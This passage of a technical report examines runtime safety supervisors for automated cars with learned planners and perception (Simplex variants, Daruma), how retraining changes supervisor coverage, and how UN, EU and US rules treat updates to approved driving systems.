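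When an assumption is false, coverage is a statistical quantity and depends on the planner. In the two-danger example, suppose a proof raises coverage for easy dangers from 0.9 to 1. Retraining now doubles the supervised car's crash rate, from 0.8 to 1.6, because all the remaining crashes come from hard dangers. Both rates are still lower than they would be without the proof.

A planner can also change how often a false assumption matters. In the motorcycle example, the old planner kept 30 metres back, so a supervisor whose rules underestimated the rider's braking would still have been enough. With the retrained planner, the same rules would allow a crash, so coverage would be lower.

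Engineers may also have made a mistake in the proof or in the program that carries it out. Littlewood and Rushby (2009), in *Reasoning about the Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, show how to allow for this. They consider systems with two channels, either of which can bring the system to a safe state. In a nuclear plant, for example, either channel can shut down the reactor. Channel A is complex and fails with probability p(A) each time the system needs it. Channel B is so simple that it might be perfect, meaning that it will never fail however long it runs. The probability that it isn't perfect is p(B). The probability that the whole system fails when needed is then at most

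p(A) × p(B)

The system can fail only if A fails and B is imperfect. Littlewood and Rushby make the worst-case assumption that an imperfect B fails every time A does. If the probability that A fails and the probability that B is imperfect are both known, learning that B is imperfect doesn't make A any more likely to fail on a given occasion, so the two probabilities can be multiplied. If A has a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing and there is a 1% chance that B is imperfect, the system has at most a 1 in 100,000 chance of failing on a given occasion.

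If the planner is channel A and the supervisor is channel B, retraining changes p(A) but not p(B), so the company would only have to retest the planner. That shortcut fails for an ordinary supervisor, because two channels that can both fail may tend to fail in the same situations.

But no supervisor for a car is perfect on every road, since other vehicles sometimes brake harder than its rules assume. The multiplication is therefore valid only for dangers inside the proof's assumptions, and the supervised car's expected crash rate is at most

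R₁ × p(B) + R₂ × (1 − c)

where R₁ is the planner's own crash rate inside the assumptions, R₂ is its crash rate outside them, and c is the supervisor's coverage outside them. Suppose R₁ is 100 crashes per million kilometres, R₂ is 2, p(B) is 1% and c is 0.2. The dangers inside the assumptions then contribute at most 1 crash, and those outside contribute 1.6. (The figures are invented.) Retraining can change R₁, R₂ and c, so a company still has to find out how the new planner and the supervisor behave together when an assumption fails.

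### Testing the pair again after every update

Terrosi and colleagues conclude that a company should measure the safety of the controller and monitor together every time the controller changes. They acknowledge that this takes much more work than assessing the two separately, which engineers often recommend.

With the figures from the start of this section, the shortcut saves no driving. To show with 95% confidence that a car crashes less than once per million kilometres, a company has to drive it for about three million kilometres without a crash. The shortcut needs a much shorter test to measure the planner's own crash rate, but it also needs evidence of the supervisor's coverage. Preventing 300 crashes out of 300 would be enough to support a claim of 99% coverage, provided they are crashes that the new planner would cause. At one every 10,000 km, collecting them takes three million kilometres.

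A company can drive most of those kilometres in simulation and replay each crash with the supervisor switched on, as Terrosi and colleagues did. The results are only as good as the simulator's models of the sensors, the brakes and other drivers. Engineers could also stage dangerous situations, which takes less driving, but the mix they choose may not match the mix that the new planner gets into.

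It would make sense to start with the scenarios that the old planner passed and the new one fails, which a company would already have listed if it followed the advice of Li and colleagues. Popov and Strigini's condition rules out these new failures. Even if there are none, the company still has to check the scenarios that both planners fail, because the new planner might fail them differently, for example by swerving into an obstacle beside the road instead of braking too late for one ahead.

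Terrosi and colleagues also ask whether training a controller on the monitor's alerts would reduce coverage further. *Runtime-Safety-Guided Policy Repair* (2020) proposes similar training, which uses a safety controller's interventions to create new training data for the learned controller. Such training focuses on dangers that the safety controller already detects. In the two-danger example, removing one of those dangers prevents only 0.1 crashes, so even a small increase in hard dangers could cancel the benefit. The supervised car would still become safer if the training caused no new failures.

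A company can test a retrained planner together with its supervisor before release. But if the planner keeps learning on the road, the supervisor's coverage could change during a drive, before anyone has measured the change.

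## Supervisors that depend on learned perception: Synergistic Simplex

A supervisor's proof assumes correct measurements of distance and speed. In most automated cars, many of those measurements come from neural networks, which can miss an obstacle altogether.

### A missed pedestrian

Take the car from the wall example, travelling at 15 m/s, whose supervisor accepts any command while the nearest obstacle is at least about 21 metres away. A pedestrian is standing in the lane 25 metres ahead, and a parked van blocks the lane 60 metres ahead. The network detects the van but misses the pedestrian. At every check, the nearest obstacle in the supervisor's data is the van, so the supervisor lets the planner carry on. The car hits the pedestrian at 54 km/h with the van still 35 metres away, and it has obeyed the rule throughout. (The example is invented.)

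Real crashes have followed this pattern. *Perception Simplex* (Bansal, Kim and colleagues, 2022) lists four fatal crashes with public investigation reports. The software failed to detect a truck in one crash, a semi-trailer in another and a roadside crash cushion in a third. In the fourth, in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018, it kept reclassifying a pedestrian and ended up ignoring the person. Bansal and colleagues note that these failures did not necessarily cause the crashes.

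Wrong distances are easier to handle than missed obstacles. If the car underestimates a distance, it brakes too early. An overestimate is dangerous, but the supervisor can allow for it if the error has a known limit. In their tests, Bansal and colleagues accepted overestimates of up to 10 centimetres plus 5% of the distance. With that limit, the supervisor in the wall example would require a measured distance of about 22.2 metres instead of 21.0. A margin doesn't help with the missed pedestrian, because there is no measurement to correct.

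### What a geometric detector can be proved to find

Perception Simplex applies the Simplex idea to perception. Learned software drives the car, while a separate safety layer looks for obstacles with Depth Clustering, a lidar algorithm with no learned parts. If Depth Clustering finds an obstacle that the learned software has missed, and the car could hit it before stopping, the safety layer brakes.

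The safety layer's task is much simpler than the network's. To avoid a collision, the car only has to stay out of the area the obstacles cover, whether they are pedestrians or bins. The detector has to measure the distance to each obstacle, within a limited error, and the stretch of road it blocks. Changing classifications like those in Tempe couldn't make the detector drop an obstacle, because it doesn't classify anything.

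A rotating lidar has a stack of lasers, each tilted at a different angle. The line between the points that two neighbouring lasers hit is horizontal on a flat road and vertical on the back of a van. Depth Clustering works outwards from the car, calculates the slope of each line, and marks the start of an obstacle wherever the slope changes by more than 10 degrees.

Suppose two neighbouring lasers hit a vertical obstacle on level ground. The slope changes by some angle α between the road and the line from the last point on the road to the first point on the obstacle. The line between the two points on the obstacle is vertical, so the next change is 90 − α degrees. The changes add up to 90 degrees, so at least one is 45 degrees or more, and the algorithm can't miss the obstacle. This analysis first appeared in *Verifiable Obstacle Detection* (Bansal, Kim and colleagues, 2022), and *Synergistic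 Perception and Control Simplex for Verifiable Safe Vertical Landing* (2023) extends it to air taxis.

The laser beams spread apart with distance, so an obstacle further away has to be taller to guarantee detection. Bansal and colleagues express the minimum height at distance x as kx + b, where k and b depend on the lidar and the algorithm's settings. The algorithm always detects an obstacle at least that tall. With the 64-laser lidar on Waymo's research vehicles, the minimum height was under half a metre everywhere within 75 metres. That is low enough to detect a standing child, but perhaps not somebody lying in the road far ahead.

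The guarantee has several conditions:

- The laser light has to come back. Fog, rain and dust can prevent this, and so can very reflective, absorbent or transparent surfaces.
- The obstacle has to be wide enough for the lasers to hit it, which means about 17 centimetres at 75 metres.
- At least one laser has to hit the road in front of the obstacle. Waymo's roof lidar first hits the road 6.7 metres away, so other lidars have to cover the area closer to the car.

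The proof also covers only the step of Depth Clustering that separates obstacles from the road. Later steps filter out noise and draw boundaries around objects, and in principle one of these could discard a real obstacle.

### From detection range to a speed limit

If the detector is certain to find an obstacle at a known distance, engineers can calculate how fast the car may go. With a for the braking, L for the computing delay and D for the distance available, the highest safe speed is

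v = √((aL)² + 2aD) − aL

For a simulated car with a 32-laser lidar, braking at 7.5 m/s² and a delay of 0.01 seconds, the limit was 17.7 m/s (64 km/h). The obstacle was the back of a parked saloon. The lidar had a range of 100 metres, but this limit implies that detection was guaranteed only within about 21 metres. The assumed delay was slightly too short, because the detector and the fault check together took up to 0.048 seconds in the tests. A delay of 0.048 seconds lowers the limit to about 17.4 m/s.

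Weather matters far more. By Bansal and colleagues' rule of thumb, haze cuts a lidar's range to a tenth and dense fog cuts it to a hundredth. In haze, the simulated car's lidar would have a range of 10 metres, which would limit the car to about 44 km/h. In dense fog, the range would be 1 metre, but the lidar's beams first hit the road at 3.9 metres, so the detector would provide no guarantee.

Bansal and colleagues tested the detector on 16 clear-weather scenes recorded by Waymo, with 7,565 labelled obstacles that the car could have hit. An automatic comparison confirmed 7,402 detections. The researchers inspected the other 163 by hand and found no real misses, attributing 153 to inaccurate labels and 10 to a single vehicle that the algorithm had split in two. This is encouraging, but they judged the doubtful cases themselves, and many of the 7,565 labels probably refer to the same vehicles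 in consecutive frames.

They also ran 2,400 simulations of a car approaching a stationary vehicle. When the car began below the speed limit and they suppressed the network's detections, the outcomes matched those of a car that braked from the start.

The speed limit protects only against obstacles that are stationary or moving away. The safety layer also corrects only missed detections. If the network detects a deer and the planner drives towards it anyway, the safety layer doesn't brake, because hitting the deer may be better than causing a collision with other vehicles. A company would therefore also need a supervisor for the planner, such as one based on RSS.

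### Letting the supervisor use learned outputs

Perception Simplex brakes too often because it has no information about lanes. A car parked in the next lane can trigger an emergency stop. The learned software does detect lanes, but safety standards traditionally keep unverified outputs out of the safety layer. *Synergistic Simplex*, from May 2026, works out when the safety layer may use those outputs.

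The analysis treats the driving software as a graph. Each function is a point, and an arrow from one function to another means that a fault in the first can spread to the second. The graph has no loops, and every chain of arrows ends at one function, such as the planner. Whether the safety layer may use a learned function depends on how that function is connected to the learned obstacle detector:

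| Position of the learned function | Example | May the safety layer use it? |
|---|---|---|
| Independent: no chain of arrows connects it with the obstacle detector | Lane detection | Yes |
| Upstream: the obstacle detector depends on it | Preparing the sensor data | No |
| Downstream: it depends on the obstacle detector | Refining the list of obstacles | Excluded and left to future work |

Suppose the obstacle detector misses an obstacle while lane detection works. Lane detection doesn't depend on the obstacle detector, directly or indirectly, so the failure can't corrupt the lanes. The safety layer still catches the obstacle using the correct lanes and its own lidar detections, so the guarantee of Perception Simplex still holds.

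An upstream function can cause both detectors to fail at once. For example, a program that removes rain from lidar data might also remove the points from a pedestrian. If the safety layer used the filtered data, both it and the network would miss the pedestrian. A downstream function would create a loop, so the analysis would have to track faults over time.

The price of using lanes appears when lane detection and obstacle detection fail together. Let p be the probability that the lane fault endangers the car by itself, q the probability that the missed obstacle would do so without a safety layer, and r the probability that the lane fault also spoils the safety layer. The probability of danger is then

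- p + q − pq without a safety layer
- p with Perception Simplex
- p + qr − pqr with Synergistic Simplex.

With invented values of 0.2 for p, 0.9 for q and 0.5 for r, these come to 0.92, 0.20 and 0.56. The paper calls the added risk marginal, but it can be large under the formula. How much it matters depends on how often both functions fail at the same time.

For instance, the network might miss a pedestrian and also draw the car's lane too far to the left, so that the pedestrian seems to be standing in the next lane. Perception Simplex would brake, but Synergistic Simplex would only ease off the throttle. The paper excludes this case from both guarantees because a car that misplaces its lane could drift into oncoming traffic anyway. This is reasonable for the car as a whole. But Bansal and colleagues' speed limit doesn't depend on lanes, so the new architecture guarantees less about avoiding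 stationary obstacles.

In Synergistic Simplex, the safety layer also sends information back to the planner. When the planner's command breaks a safety constraint, the safety layer reports which one and requests a new command. The car carries out the new command only if it passes the check, and otherwise brakes. Every command the car carries out therefore either passes the check or comes from the fallback, although the paper explicitly requires only the fallback's commands to keep the car in a recoverable state.

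### How much braking the lane information avoided

The researchers tested the use of lanes in the CARLA simulator, with TransFuser++, an end-to-end network, as the driver. They recorded its commands on an empty road and replayed them with a stationary obstacle present, as if the network had missed it. The safety layer brakes for obstacles in the car's own lane, eases off the throttle for those in adjacent lanes and ignores the rest. Each combination had ten runs:

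| | Collisions, obstacle in the car's lane | Routes completed, obstacle beside the lane |
|---|---|---|
| Network alone | 10 | 10 |
| Perception Simplex | 0 | 1 |
| Synergistic Simplex | 0 | 7 |

A difference as large as that between 1 and 7 would arise by chance about one time in fifty. The completed trips still took about 15 seconds instead of 10.5, because the car kept slowing down.

These experiments measure the benefit of lane information but not the risk of relying on it. The researchers assumed that lane detection was always correct, so they never tested the case in which both functions fail. They ran every test in clear weather with no other traffic. Obstacles in the next lane were also harmless because they were designed to stay there, whereas a pedestrian waiting there might step out.

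TransFuser++ can't accept external constraints, so the researchers tested the messages to the planner separately, in nuPlan. The car completed 29 of 39 routes with an obstacle in its lane, because the planner sometimes changed lanes before the safety layer had to brake. The researchers don't report how many routes the same planner completed without the messages, so the size of the benefit is unclear.

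### If the perception network keeps learning

*Synergistic Simplex* doesn't discuss retraining, so these consequences are inferences from its conditions:

| Condition | After the network's weights change |
|---|---|
| The lidar algorithm finds every obstacle above the height limit | Still holds |
| The fallback can stop the car in time | Still holds |
| Every command passes the check or comes from the fallback | Still holds |
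| Lane detection and obstacle detection are independent | Depends on the reason for believing it |
| Lane detection is correct | Needs checking again |
| The two functions rarely fail together | Needs checking again |

The first three conditions still hold when the network's weights change, because none of them refers to the weights. Independence still holds if engineers established it from the wiring, by checking that neither function receives the other's output. If they relied on tests in which faults did not spread, they would have to repeat those tests. A new release might also change the wiring. For example, developers could feed detected cars into lane detection, because queues of cars help show where the lanes are. Lane detection would then be a downstream function and would be excluded.

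Two functions can be independent in this sense, with no arrows between them, and still share sensors, training data or the early layers of one network. Retraining a shared layer to recognise lanes better at night could also change obstacle detection and make both functions fail on the same wet road. The theorem would still be true, but its guarantee would apply to the car less often.

Adaptation during the drive causes a deeper problem. P²-TTA updates perception partly from the planner's error, so a fault in obstacle detection can affect the plan, then the next update, and then lane detection. This is the kind of loop that the graph must not contain. A company could avoid it by running the safety layer's lane detection on a separate network with frozen weights, but the car would need more computing power, and the frozen network would still have to handle new roads and markings.

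### Comparing whole driving systems: Daruma

Perception Simplex checks for one kind of error, a missed solid obstacle. Daruma, a design from the chipmaker NXP and Dutch research partners, checks for disagreements between two or more complete driving systems, called channels, in the same car. Each channel has its own sensors and software.

In *Characterization and Mitigation of Insufficiencies in Automated Driving Systems*, Fu, Seemann and colleagues (2024) analysed over 2,500 cases from 2021 in which test cars in California left automated mode. Shortcomings in sensors and algorithms that were working as built caused five times as many of these cases as faults did. A second copy of the same system would share those shortcomings, but a different system might not.

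Daruma checks each channel's planned path against every channel's world model, its picture of the surroundings. If channel A plans to drive through a spot where channel B has detected a pedestrian, A's safety score falls. An arbiter uses the scores to choose which channel drives. The channels can't simply vote, because one may plan to pass a stopped lorry while another plans to wait behind it, and both plans may be safe. *The Safety Shell* (2023) describes such an arbiter, which doesn't switch channels for every risk and allows a short delay for the channels to correct a false alarm.

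Hanselaar, Venkatesha Prasad and Silvas (2025), in *Online Automotive Hazardous Scenario Identification*, used the same comparisons to find hazardous scenarios for engineers to analyse. They ran two learned driving systems, LAV and Transfuser, on six routes in CARLA. Their program compared how many objects each system detected, where each placed the car, and the safety scores. It identified 87% of the scenarios that the person running the simulation judged hazardous. Of the 125 contributing problems it traced, 67 lay in the planned movement, 49 in the world model and 6 in the car's estimated position. The other 3 had no known cause.

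The operator judged 48% of the flagged hazards to be unrealistic, and these arose because LAV's world model was overly conservative. In a test fleet, engineers could sort through such reports afterwards, but an arbiter that acted on every one would often change channels or stop the car unnecessarily. Hanselaar and colleagues don't give the number of scenarios behind either percentage, which makes their precision hard to judge.

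The comparison did show that Transfuser had a serious fault: it wasn't detecting pedestrians. A supervisor that relied on Transfuser's list of obstacles would have had no sign that the list was incomplete, however good its distance rules were. Daruma also doesn't need a rule for each hazard in advance, so it can help find the unknown scenarios of area 3. In a related thesis, *Continuous Improvement of Driving Automation* (Selva Kumar, 2024), flagged scenarios are saved as files that engineers can replay in a simulator, so a hazard that nobody had specified can become a test for the next release.

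### When both channels make the same mistake

If both channels miss the same object, their world models match and the comparison raises no alarm. Selva Kumar records a scene in which LAV and Transfuser both missed a bicycle.

Such shared errors can be much more common than the channels' separate error rates suggest. Suppose 1% of cyclists are hard to detect, for example because they wear dark clothes at night. Each channel misses half of these cyclists and none of the others, so each has an error rate of 1 in 200. If the errors were independent, both channels would miss the same cyclist 1 time in 40,000. But they fail on the same group, and even if chance decides which of those cyclists each one misses, both miss 1 in 400 of all cyclists. (The figures are invented.)

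Giving the channels different sensors reduces this risk. As Fu and colleagues describe it, Mobileye's True Redundancy uses only cameras in one channel and only radar and lidar in the other. The detector in Perception Simplex differs from the network in having no training data, so it can't share a blind spot that the network learned, although fog could still blind a lidar that both use.

Continued learning could make the channels more alike. If a company retrains both on the same fleet data, or trains one to imitate the other, they will probably disagree less often. Engineers could mistake the drop in alarms for an improvement in safety.

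A company could also use the comparison to check an update, by running the old checkpoint alongside the new one without letting the old one steer. In the motorcycle example, a program that compared the two planners' paths could flag the shorter gap behind the rider even though no requirement covers it. But a planner retrained from the old checkpoint starts with the same weights and may keep its mistakes, so both versions could easily miss the same cyclist.

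## UN Regulation No. 185 and the rules for changing an approved system

A manufacturer may need an authority's permission, as well as good test results, to release a retrained planner. Under type approval, which the European Union uses, an authority examines and approves a type of vehicle before the manufacturer may sell it. If the manufacturer then retrains the planner, somebody has to decide whether the car still has the approved system.

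On 24 June 2026 the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, where governments agree on technical rules for vehicles under the UN, adopted the first worldwide rules for automated driving systems. According to AUTOCRYPT's *The UN GTR for ADS*, a guide from a software supplier, the forum put the same technical requirements into two regulations because its members work under two treaties:

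- UN Regulation No. 185 belongs to a treaty of 1958. Countries that apply the regulation recognise each other's type approvals.
- Global Technical Regulation No. 26 belongs to a treaty of 1998, which includes countries without type approval, such as the United States. It affects manufacturers only where a country writes it into national law.

### What the two regulations require

Both regulations cover systems that can do the whole driving task within their operational design domain, so they cover Waymo's robotaxis but not Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised).

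Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's account of the January draft, describes the main duties of a manufacturer:

- It runs a safety management system, meaning company procedures for managing safety from development until after deployment. Internal and external auditors check these procedures periodically.
- It presents a safety case arguing that the driving system is free from unreasonable risk.
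- It tests the system in simulation, on tracks and on real roads, and shows that the simulation results are credible.
- It monitors the cars in service, investigates safety-relevant events and reports them to the authorities.
- It fits a recorder that stores safety-related data.

The forum's members amended the draft before the vote. GlobalAutoRegs, an online catalogue of vehicle regulations, lists changes for Regulation No. 185 that mostly fix wording and numbering, although some concern fallback manoeuvres and data recording.

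A co-chair of the drafting group told the forum in March that the regulations rely more on the safety management system, the safety case and monitoring than on strict pass/fail criteria, according to minutes in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems : Proposal for a new UN Regulation* (2026). The draft's driving rules are also general. Sidley quotes one of them: "the driving behaviour of the ADS shall not cause a collision".

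This rule leaves the manufacturer to identify each hazard and work out the safe distances. If the company's engineers don't consider a motorcycle braking hard, an auditor could find every procedure in order and the specification would still have that gap.

General rules have the advantage of applying to systems nobody has designed yet. A fixed list of tests would be easier to enforce, but a company could train its planner to pass those tests without making it safer in other situations.

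### When and where they apply

Regulation No. 185 is not yet in force. The United Nations notified the members of the 1958 treaty of the draft on 30 July (United Nations, 2026). They have six months to object. If more than a fifth of them do, the regulation fails; otherwise it takes effect in late January 2027. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* reported in June that the rules would take effect in about a month, which is wrong for Regulation No. 185.

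The forum established Global Technical Regulation No. 26 on the day of the vote. Twelve members voted in favour, including China, the European Union, Japan and the United States, and three abstained, according to minutes in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026). Each country then decides whether to adopt all or part of the regulation. A country that decides it can't must explain why to the forum in writing, according to NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026).

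### The earlier debate about AI

Five years before the vote, the forum's experts were discussing learning after approval. In February 2021 Russia proposed treating AI as ordinary software, with no design requirements of its own, and argued that nobody could verify its performance. An expert from CLEPA, an association of car-parts suppliers, disagreed and pointed to black-box testing and statistical methods. The expert also said regulators still had to solve the problem of continuous learning in individual vehicles, as opposed to whole fleets. The meeting ran out of time to discuss the proposal further, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Artificial intelligence definition and specifics of its application for automated road vehicles* (2021).

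In November 2023 the forum's working party on automated vehicles presented a draft resolution on AI. Two months later it renamed the draft a "guidance document" to reflect how mature the text was. The forum adopted the guidance in June 2024. The guidance recommends that software updates from AI "shall not significantly modify certified functions without resuming certification", according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Considerations on Artificial Intelligence in the context of road vehicles* (2024).

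A company can delay the release of a retrained system while it applies for a new certificate, but when a car adapts during a drive, the change takes effect before anyone can certify it.

On 19 December 2025 CLEPA and OICA, which represents carmakers, submitted a clarification of a statement on the use of AI. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2025) links it to the draft global regulation. An industry paper like this can influence the drafting but has no legal force.

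Neither Sidley nor NHTSA describes any special rule in the draft for neural networks or for learning in service. Sidley notes that the draft doesn't require any specific technology. According to GlobalAutoRegs (2026), Japan proposed in October 2026 that the drafting group consider whether end-to-end driving systems need their own requirements. Japan's concerns include that such a system's behaviour is hard to reproduce and that the cause of an accident is hard to find. For now, a learned planner seems to fall under the same general duties as any other software.

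Two older regulations already apply. UN Regulation No. 156 covers software updates, and the EU's Regulation 2022/1426 covers fully automated vehicles.

| Text | Status in late 2026 | Whom it binds |
|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation No. 185 | Open to objections until late January 2027 | Nobody yet |
| Global Technical Regulation No. 26 | Established in June 2026 | Manufacturers only through national law |
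| Guidance on AI | Adopted in June 2024 | Nobody |
| Industry clarification on AI | Submitted in December 2025 | Nobody |
| UN Regulation No. 156 | In force | Manufacturers seeking approval in countries that apply it |
| EU Regulation 2022/1426 | In force, amended in March 2026 | Manufacturers seeking EU approval of a fully automated vehicle |

### The EU's regulation and its rules for parking

The EU set its own rules before the UN did. Its *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) allows type approval of driverless vehicles for three uses: driving within a predefined area, driving a fixed route between two points, and automated valet parking, in which a car parks itself.

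The regulation defines unreasonable risk as an overall level of risk higher than that of a manually driven vehicle in a comparable service. This definition alone would let a company offset a new danger to motorcyclists with fewer crashes elsewhere, but the regulation also requires documents showing that the system is free of unreasonable risk in the relevant scenarios. An authority could therefore reject a planner that is safer on average but dangerous when merging behind a motorcycle, provided that such merging is among those scenarios.

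The EU originally allowed driverless vehicles only in small series, with at most 1,500 registrations of each type per year. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) prepares for lifting this limit for valet parking and adds specific requirements for it. A car parking itself may not exceed 30 km/h. It must avoid every collision with road users or obstacles that cut in, cross its path or stand in it. The manufacturer must specify the smallest road user that the system can detect and the distance at which the car reacts.

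A supervisor could enforce much of this with the rule from the wall example. At 30 km/h, with the same braking and acceleration, it would accept any command while the nearest obstacle is at least about 7.1 metres away. But if a child stepped out from behind a pillar 3 metres ahead, the car could stop in time only if it were travelling at about 22 km/h or less, even if the brakes acted instantly. The manufacturer would have to set a lower speed wherever pillars or parked cars hide people.

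The amendment also requires a process for assessing planned changes to the operational design domain. If a car park operator moves a ramp, for example, someone has to check whether the approved system can still drive there. The old evidence may no longer apply, even though the software hasn't changed.

### One retrained planner's route to approval

Suppose a company already has EU approval for a robotaxi. It retrains the planner to merge more smoothly and wants to replace version 12 with version 13. The process would go roughly like this:

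1. The company's engineers analyse the effects of the update and run their tests.
2. They assess whether it affects an approved system. Regulation No. 156 requires manufacturers to have a procedure for this, as part of an audited management system for software updates. For a planner, the answer is almost certainly yes.
3. The company informs the authority that granted the approval. Under the EU's general law on vehicle approval, Regulation 2018/858, it has to report any change to the details in the approval documents.
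4. The authority decides what the change requires. It can record a revision if no test needs repeating, extend the approval after further tests, or require a new approval.
5. The company releases version 13 and monitors the cars.

The authority has the final decision, but the company decides first, because the authority can assess only the changes it knows about. The approval documents under Regulation 2022/1426 describe the sensors, the software architecture and the manufacturer's validation, among other things. If version 13 has the same sensors and network architecture as version 12, most of that description remains accurate. The validation is the exception, because the company tested version 12 and the cars will now drive with different weights.

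Regulation 2022/1426 treats vehicles as one type if they don't differ in essential aspects, such as "the system characteristics and design of ADS". A company could argue that retraining leaves the design unchanged, and an authority could answer that a planner which now follows motorcycles at half the previous distance has different characteristics. The definition doesn't settle this, though the answer determines whether a lot of work is needed.

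Online adaptation fits this process badly. Regulation 2022/1426 provides for an identification number for the approval-relevant software. Once cars with the same number have adapted to different streets, the number no longer identifies the planner that was controlling the car. An authority could perhaps approve the update procedure and strict limits on what it may change. But the authority would need evidence about every set of weights within those limits, which neither Centaur nor P²-TTA provides.

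### How much change is significant

The amount of code or the number of weights changed is a poor measure of an update's significance. In the ContinualDrive experiments, adapter training badly damaged Diffusion Planner while affecting under 1% of its weights. An authority that exempted updates below that threshold would have exempted this one.

A threshold for average performance would also miss some losses. Updating Diffusion Planner with replay lowered its pass rate by 1.7 percentage points on the larger panel. If a rule required re-approval only after a drop of more than 2 points, this update would not count as significant, whatever happened in the scenarios the planner no longer passed.

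The strictest option is to count an update as significant if it fails any scenario that the approved version passed. But changing only the random seed altered which scenarios PlanTF passed, so nearly every retraining of such a planner would need re-approval. A planner whose results varied less between retrainings would need it less often. The authority could also limit the rule to scenarios in which a failure could injure someone, but it would then have to decide which scenarios those are.

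Whatever the threshold, the company should compare each update with the last version that the authority examined, as well as with the version now in the cars. In a hypothetical example, a change of less than 2 metres counts as insignificant, and each of ten updates shortens the gap a car keeps behind motorcycles by 1.5 metres. If each update were compared only with the one before it, none would need approval, but the gap would shrink from 30 metres to 15.

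In October 2026 the Netherlands proposed another approach, which GlobalAutoRegs (2026) summarises. Companies would run an AI management system with procedures for training data, model development, testing, changes and monitoring. Authorities would regulate these procedures and would not need to re-approve model updates.

The proposal would help because safety fixes sometimes have to reach cars quickly, and a separate approval for each fix would leave the faulty version on the road for longer. But companies would be judging their own updates. Waymo's school-bus fault entered service through the company's normal release process, although an approval authority might have missed it too. The proposal is also hard to reconcile with the 2024 guidance, which calls for renewed certification after significant changes. A compromise would be to let audited companies release small updates themselves and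 reserve the authority's review for large ones, but this again requires a definition of "large".

### Whether an unchanged supervisor reduces the work

None of these published accounts gives a company credit for keeping its supervisor unchanged. A manufacturer could still use the supervisor in its safety case to argue that some of the old evidence remains valid. What it could reuse follows from how supervisors work:

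| Evidence | After the planner is retrained |
|---|---|
| Tests of the brakes and tyres | Can stay |
| Proof of the supervisor's rule | Can stay if its assumptions still hold |
| Tests of the supervisor's program | Can stay if the program and its inputs are the same |
| Credibility of the simulator | Needs checking for any new manoeuvres |
| Closed-loop results for the planner | Need repeating |
| Coverage of the supervisor | Needs measuring again with the new planner |

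The company could reuse much of its evidence. If the supervisor provably prevents every collision with a stationary obstacle, the company doesn't have to show from scratch that version 13 stops for parked lorries. It only has to confirm that the supervisor's measurements don't come from a network the company has also retrained.

Having a supervisor wouldn't determine whether the change is significant. A retrained planner might begin to enter closed lanes, which a supervisor that only prevents collisions would allow. It might also make the supervisor intervene so often that other drivers run into the back of the car. The supervisor's coverage also depends on the planner, so the company still has to test the planner and supervisor together.

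Approving the supervisor separately might help. The United Kingdom's government and its approval agency have raised the related idea of approving a whole driving system as a separate unit that carmakers could fit to several types of vehicle. According to GlobalAutoRegs, they expect this to avoid repeated assessments, but warn that the requirements are hard to split and that legal responsibility could become unclear. A separately approved supervisor would raise the same difficulties, because its guarantee depends on the car's brakes and sensors.

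### UL 4600 and ISO/PAS 8800

Two voluntary standards offer more guidance on learned components. UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products, is built around the safety case, which the developer should reassess whenever the system changes, including when a learned component changes after deployment. ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, adapts the approach of ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 to AI in road vehicles. Under it, the argument for a component's safety draws on its training data, development and test results, and the developer continues to check the component in operation.

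Retraining changes the data, the trained network and the test results at once, so a company that follows either standard would have to go through most of its argument again. An adapting component is harder to fit into either standard, because the developer has to argue that it will stay safe with weights that don't exist yet. Neither standard sets a numerical limit below which a change is too small to matter. Both standards are voluntary unless a law or contract requires them.

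### Self-certification and recalls in the United States

In the United States, manufacturers certify their own vehicles, and no federal authority has to approve version 13 before its release. The law requires federal safety standards to be specific and objective. Sidley notes that the UN's approach, with its flexible safety case, is very different, and says the United States will almost certainly not copy the UN text into its regulations.

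The main federal control applies after release. If version 13 has a safety defect, the company must report it to NHTSA and fix it, as Waymo did in its recalls. The company can release any update without federal approval, so it hardly matters which updates count as significant. States can add their own conditions, as California did when it barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways.

Type approval gives an authority a chance to stop an update before any passenger is at risk, whereas a recall deals with a hazard that has already appeared on the road. But an authority can reject version 13 for its behaviour behind motorcycles only if somebody tests that situation. If nobody does, the European car runs the same planner as the American one, and regulators in both places depend on monitoring to discover the problem.

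NHTSA is also updating its guidance for automated driving. The guidance will be voluntary and may include chapters on safety management, safety cases, and continuous monitoring and enhancement after deployment. The public can comment until July 2027. In Congress, the SELF DRIVE Act would expand NHTSA's authority over automated vehicles and replace many of the states' rules.

### The next phase at the UN

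The UN drafting group's May 2026 list of future topics includes "system updates and thresholds" and a review of how countries recognise each other's approvals, according to GlobalAutoRegs (2026). The two topics are related because a country that treats a retrained planner as a new system may not accept an approval from a country that treats it as the same system.

The published summary of the list doesn't specify what the thresholds would measure. The group plans at least two rounds of amendments to both regulations, with first drafts due by January 2028 and final drafts by January 2029, according to GlobalAutoRegs. GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document* (2026) reports that a separate guidance document may come to a vote in March 2027. The guidance will explain the existing requirements but can't add new ones.

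In October 2026, the European Commission proposed stronger rules for the period after release. Manufacturers would need an emergency plan for failures that affect a whole fleet, which a bad update can cause. Findings from monitoring would also lead to a review of the approval, so the authority could reconsider version 13 even if it had accepted the change as minor.

The Commission also wants companies to track warning signs that appear before a crash, such as the distance to the vehicle in front. Researchers tested this measure on SHRP2, a collection of recorded human driving with 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. It scored 0.883 at separating crashes from normal driving, which means it would rate a randomly chosen crash as more dangerous than a randomly chosen sample of normal driving about 88% of the time.

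Tracking this distance could reveal the change in the merging planner before a vehicle hits anyone, but a fleet-wide average would probably hide it. Suppose one merge in 200 is behind a motorcycle, and version 13 cuts the gap in those merges from 30 metres to 15 but leaves all other gaps as they were. The average gap would fall by only 7.5 centimetres, so the company would see the problem only if it examined merges behind motorcycles separately.
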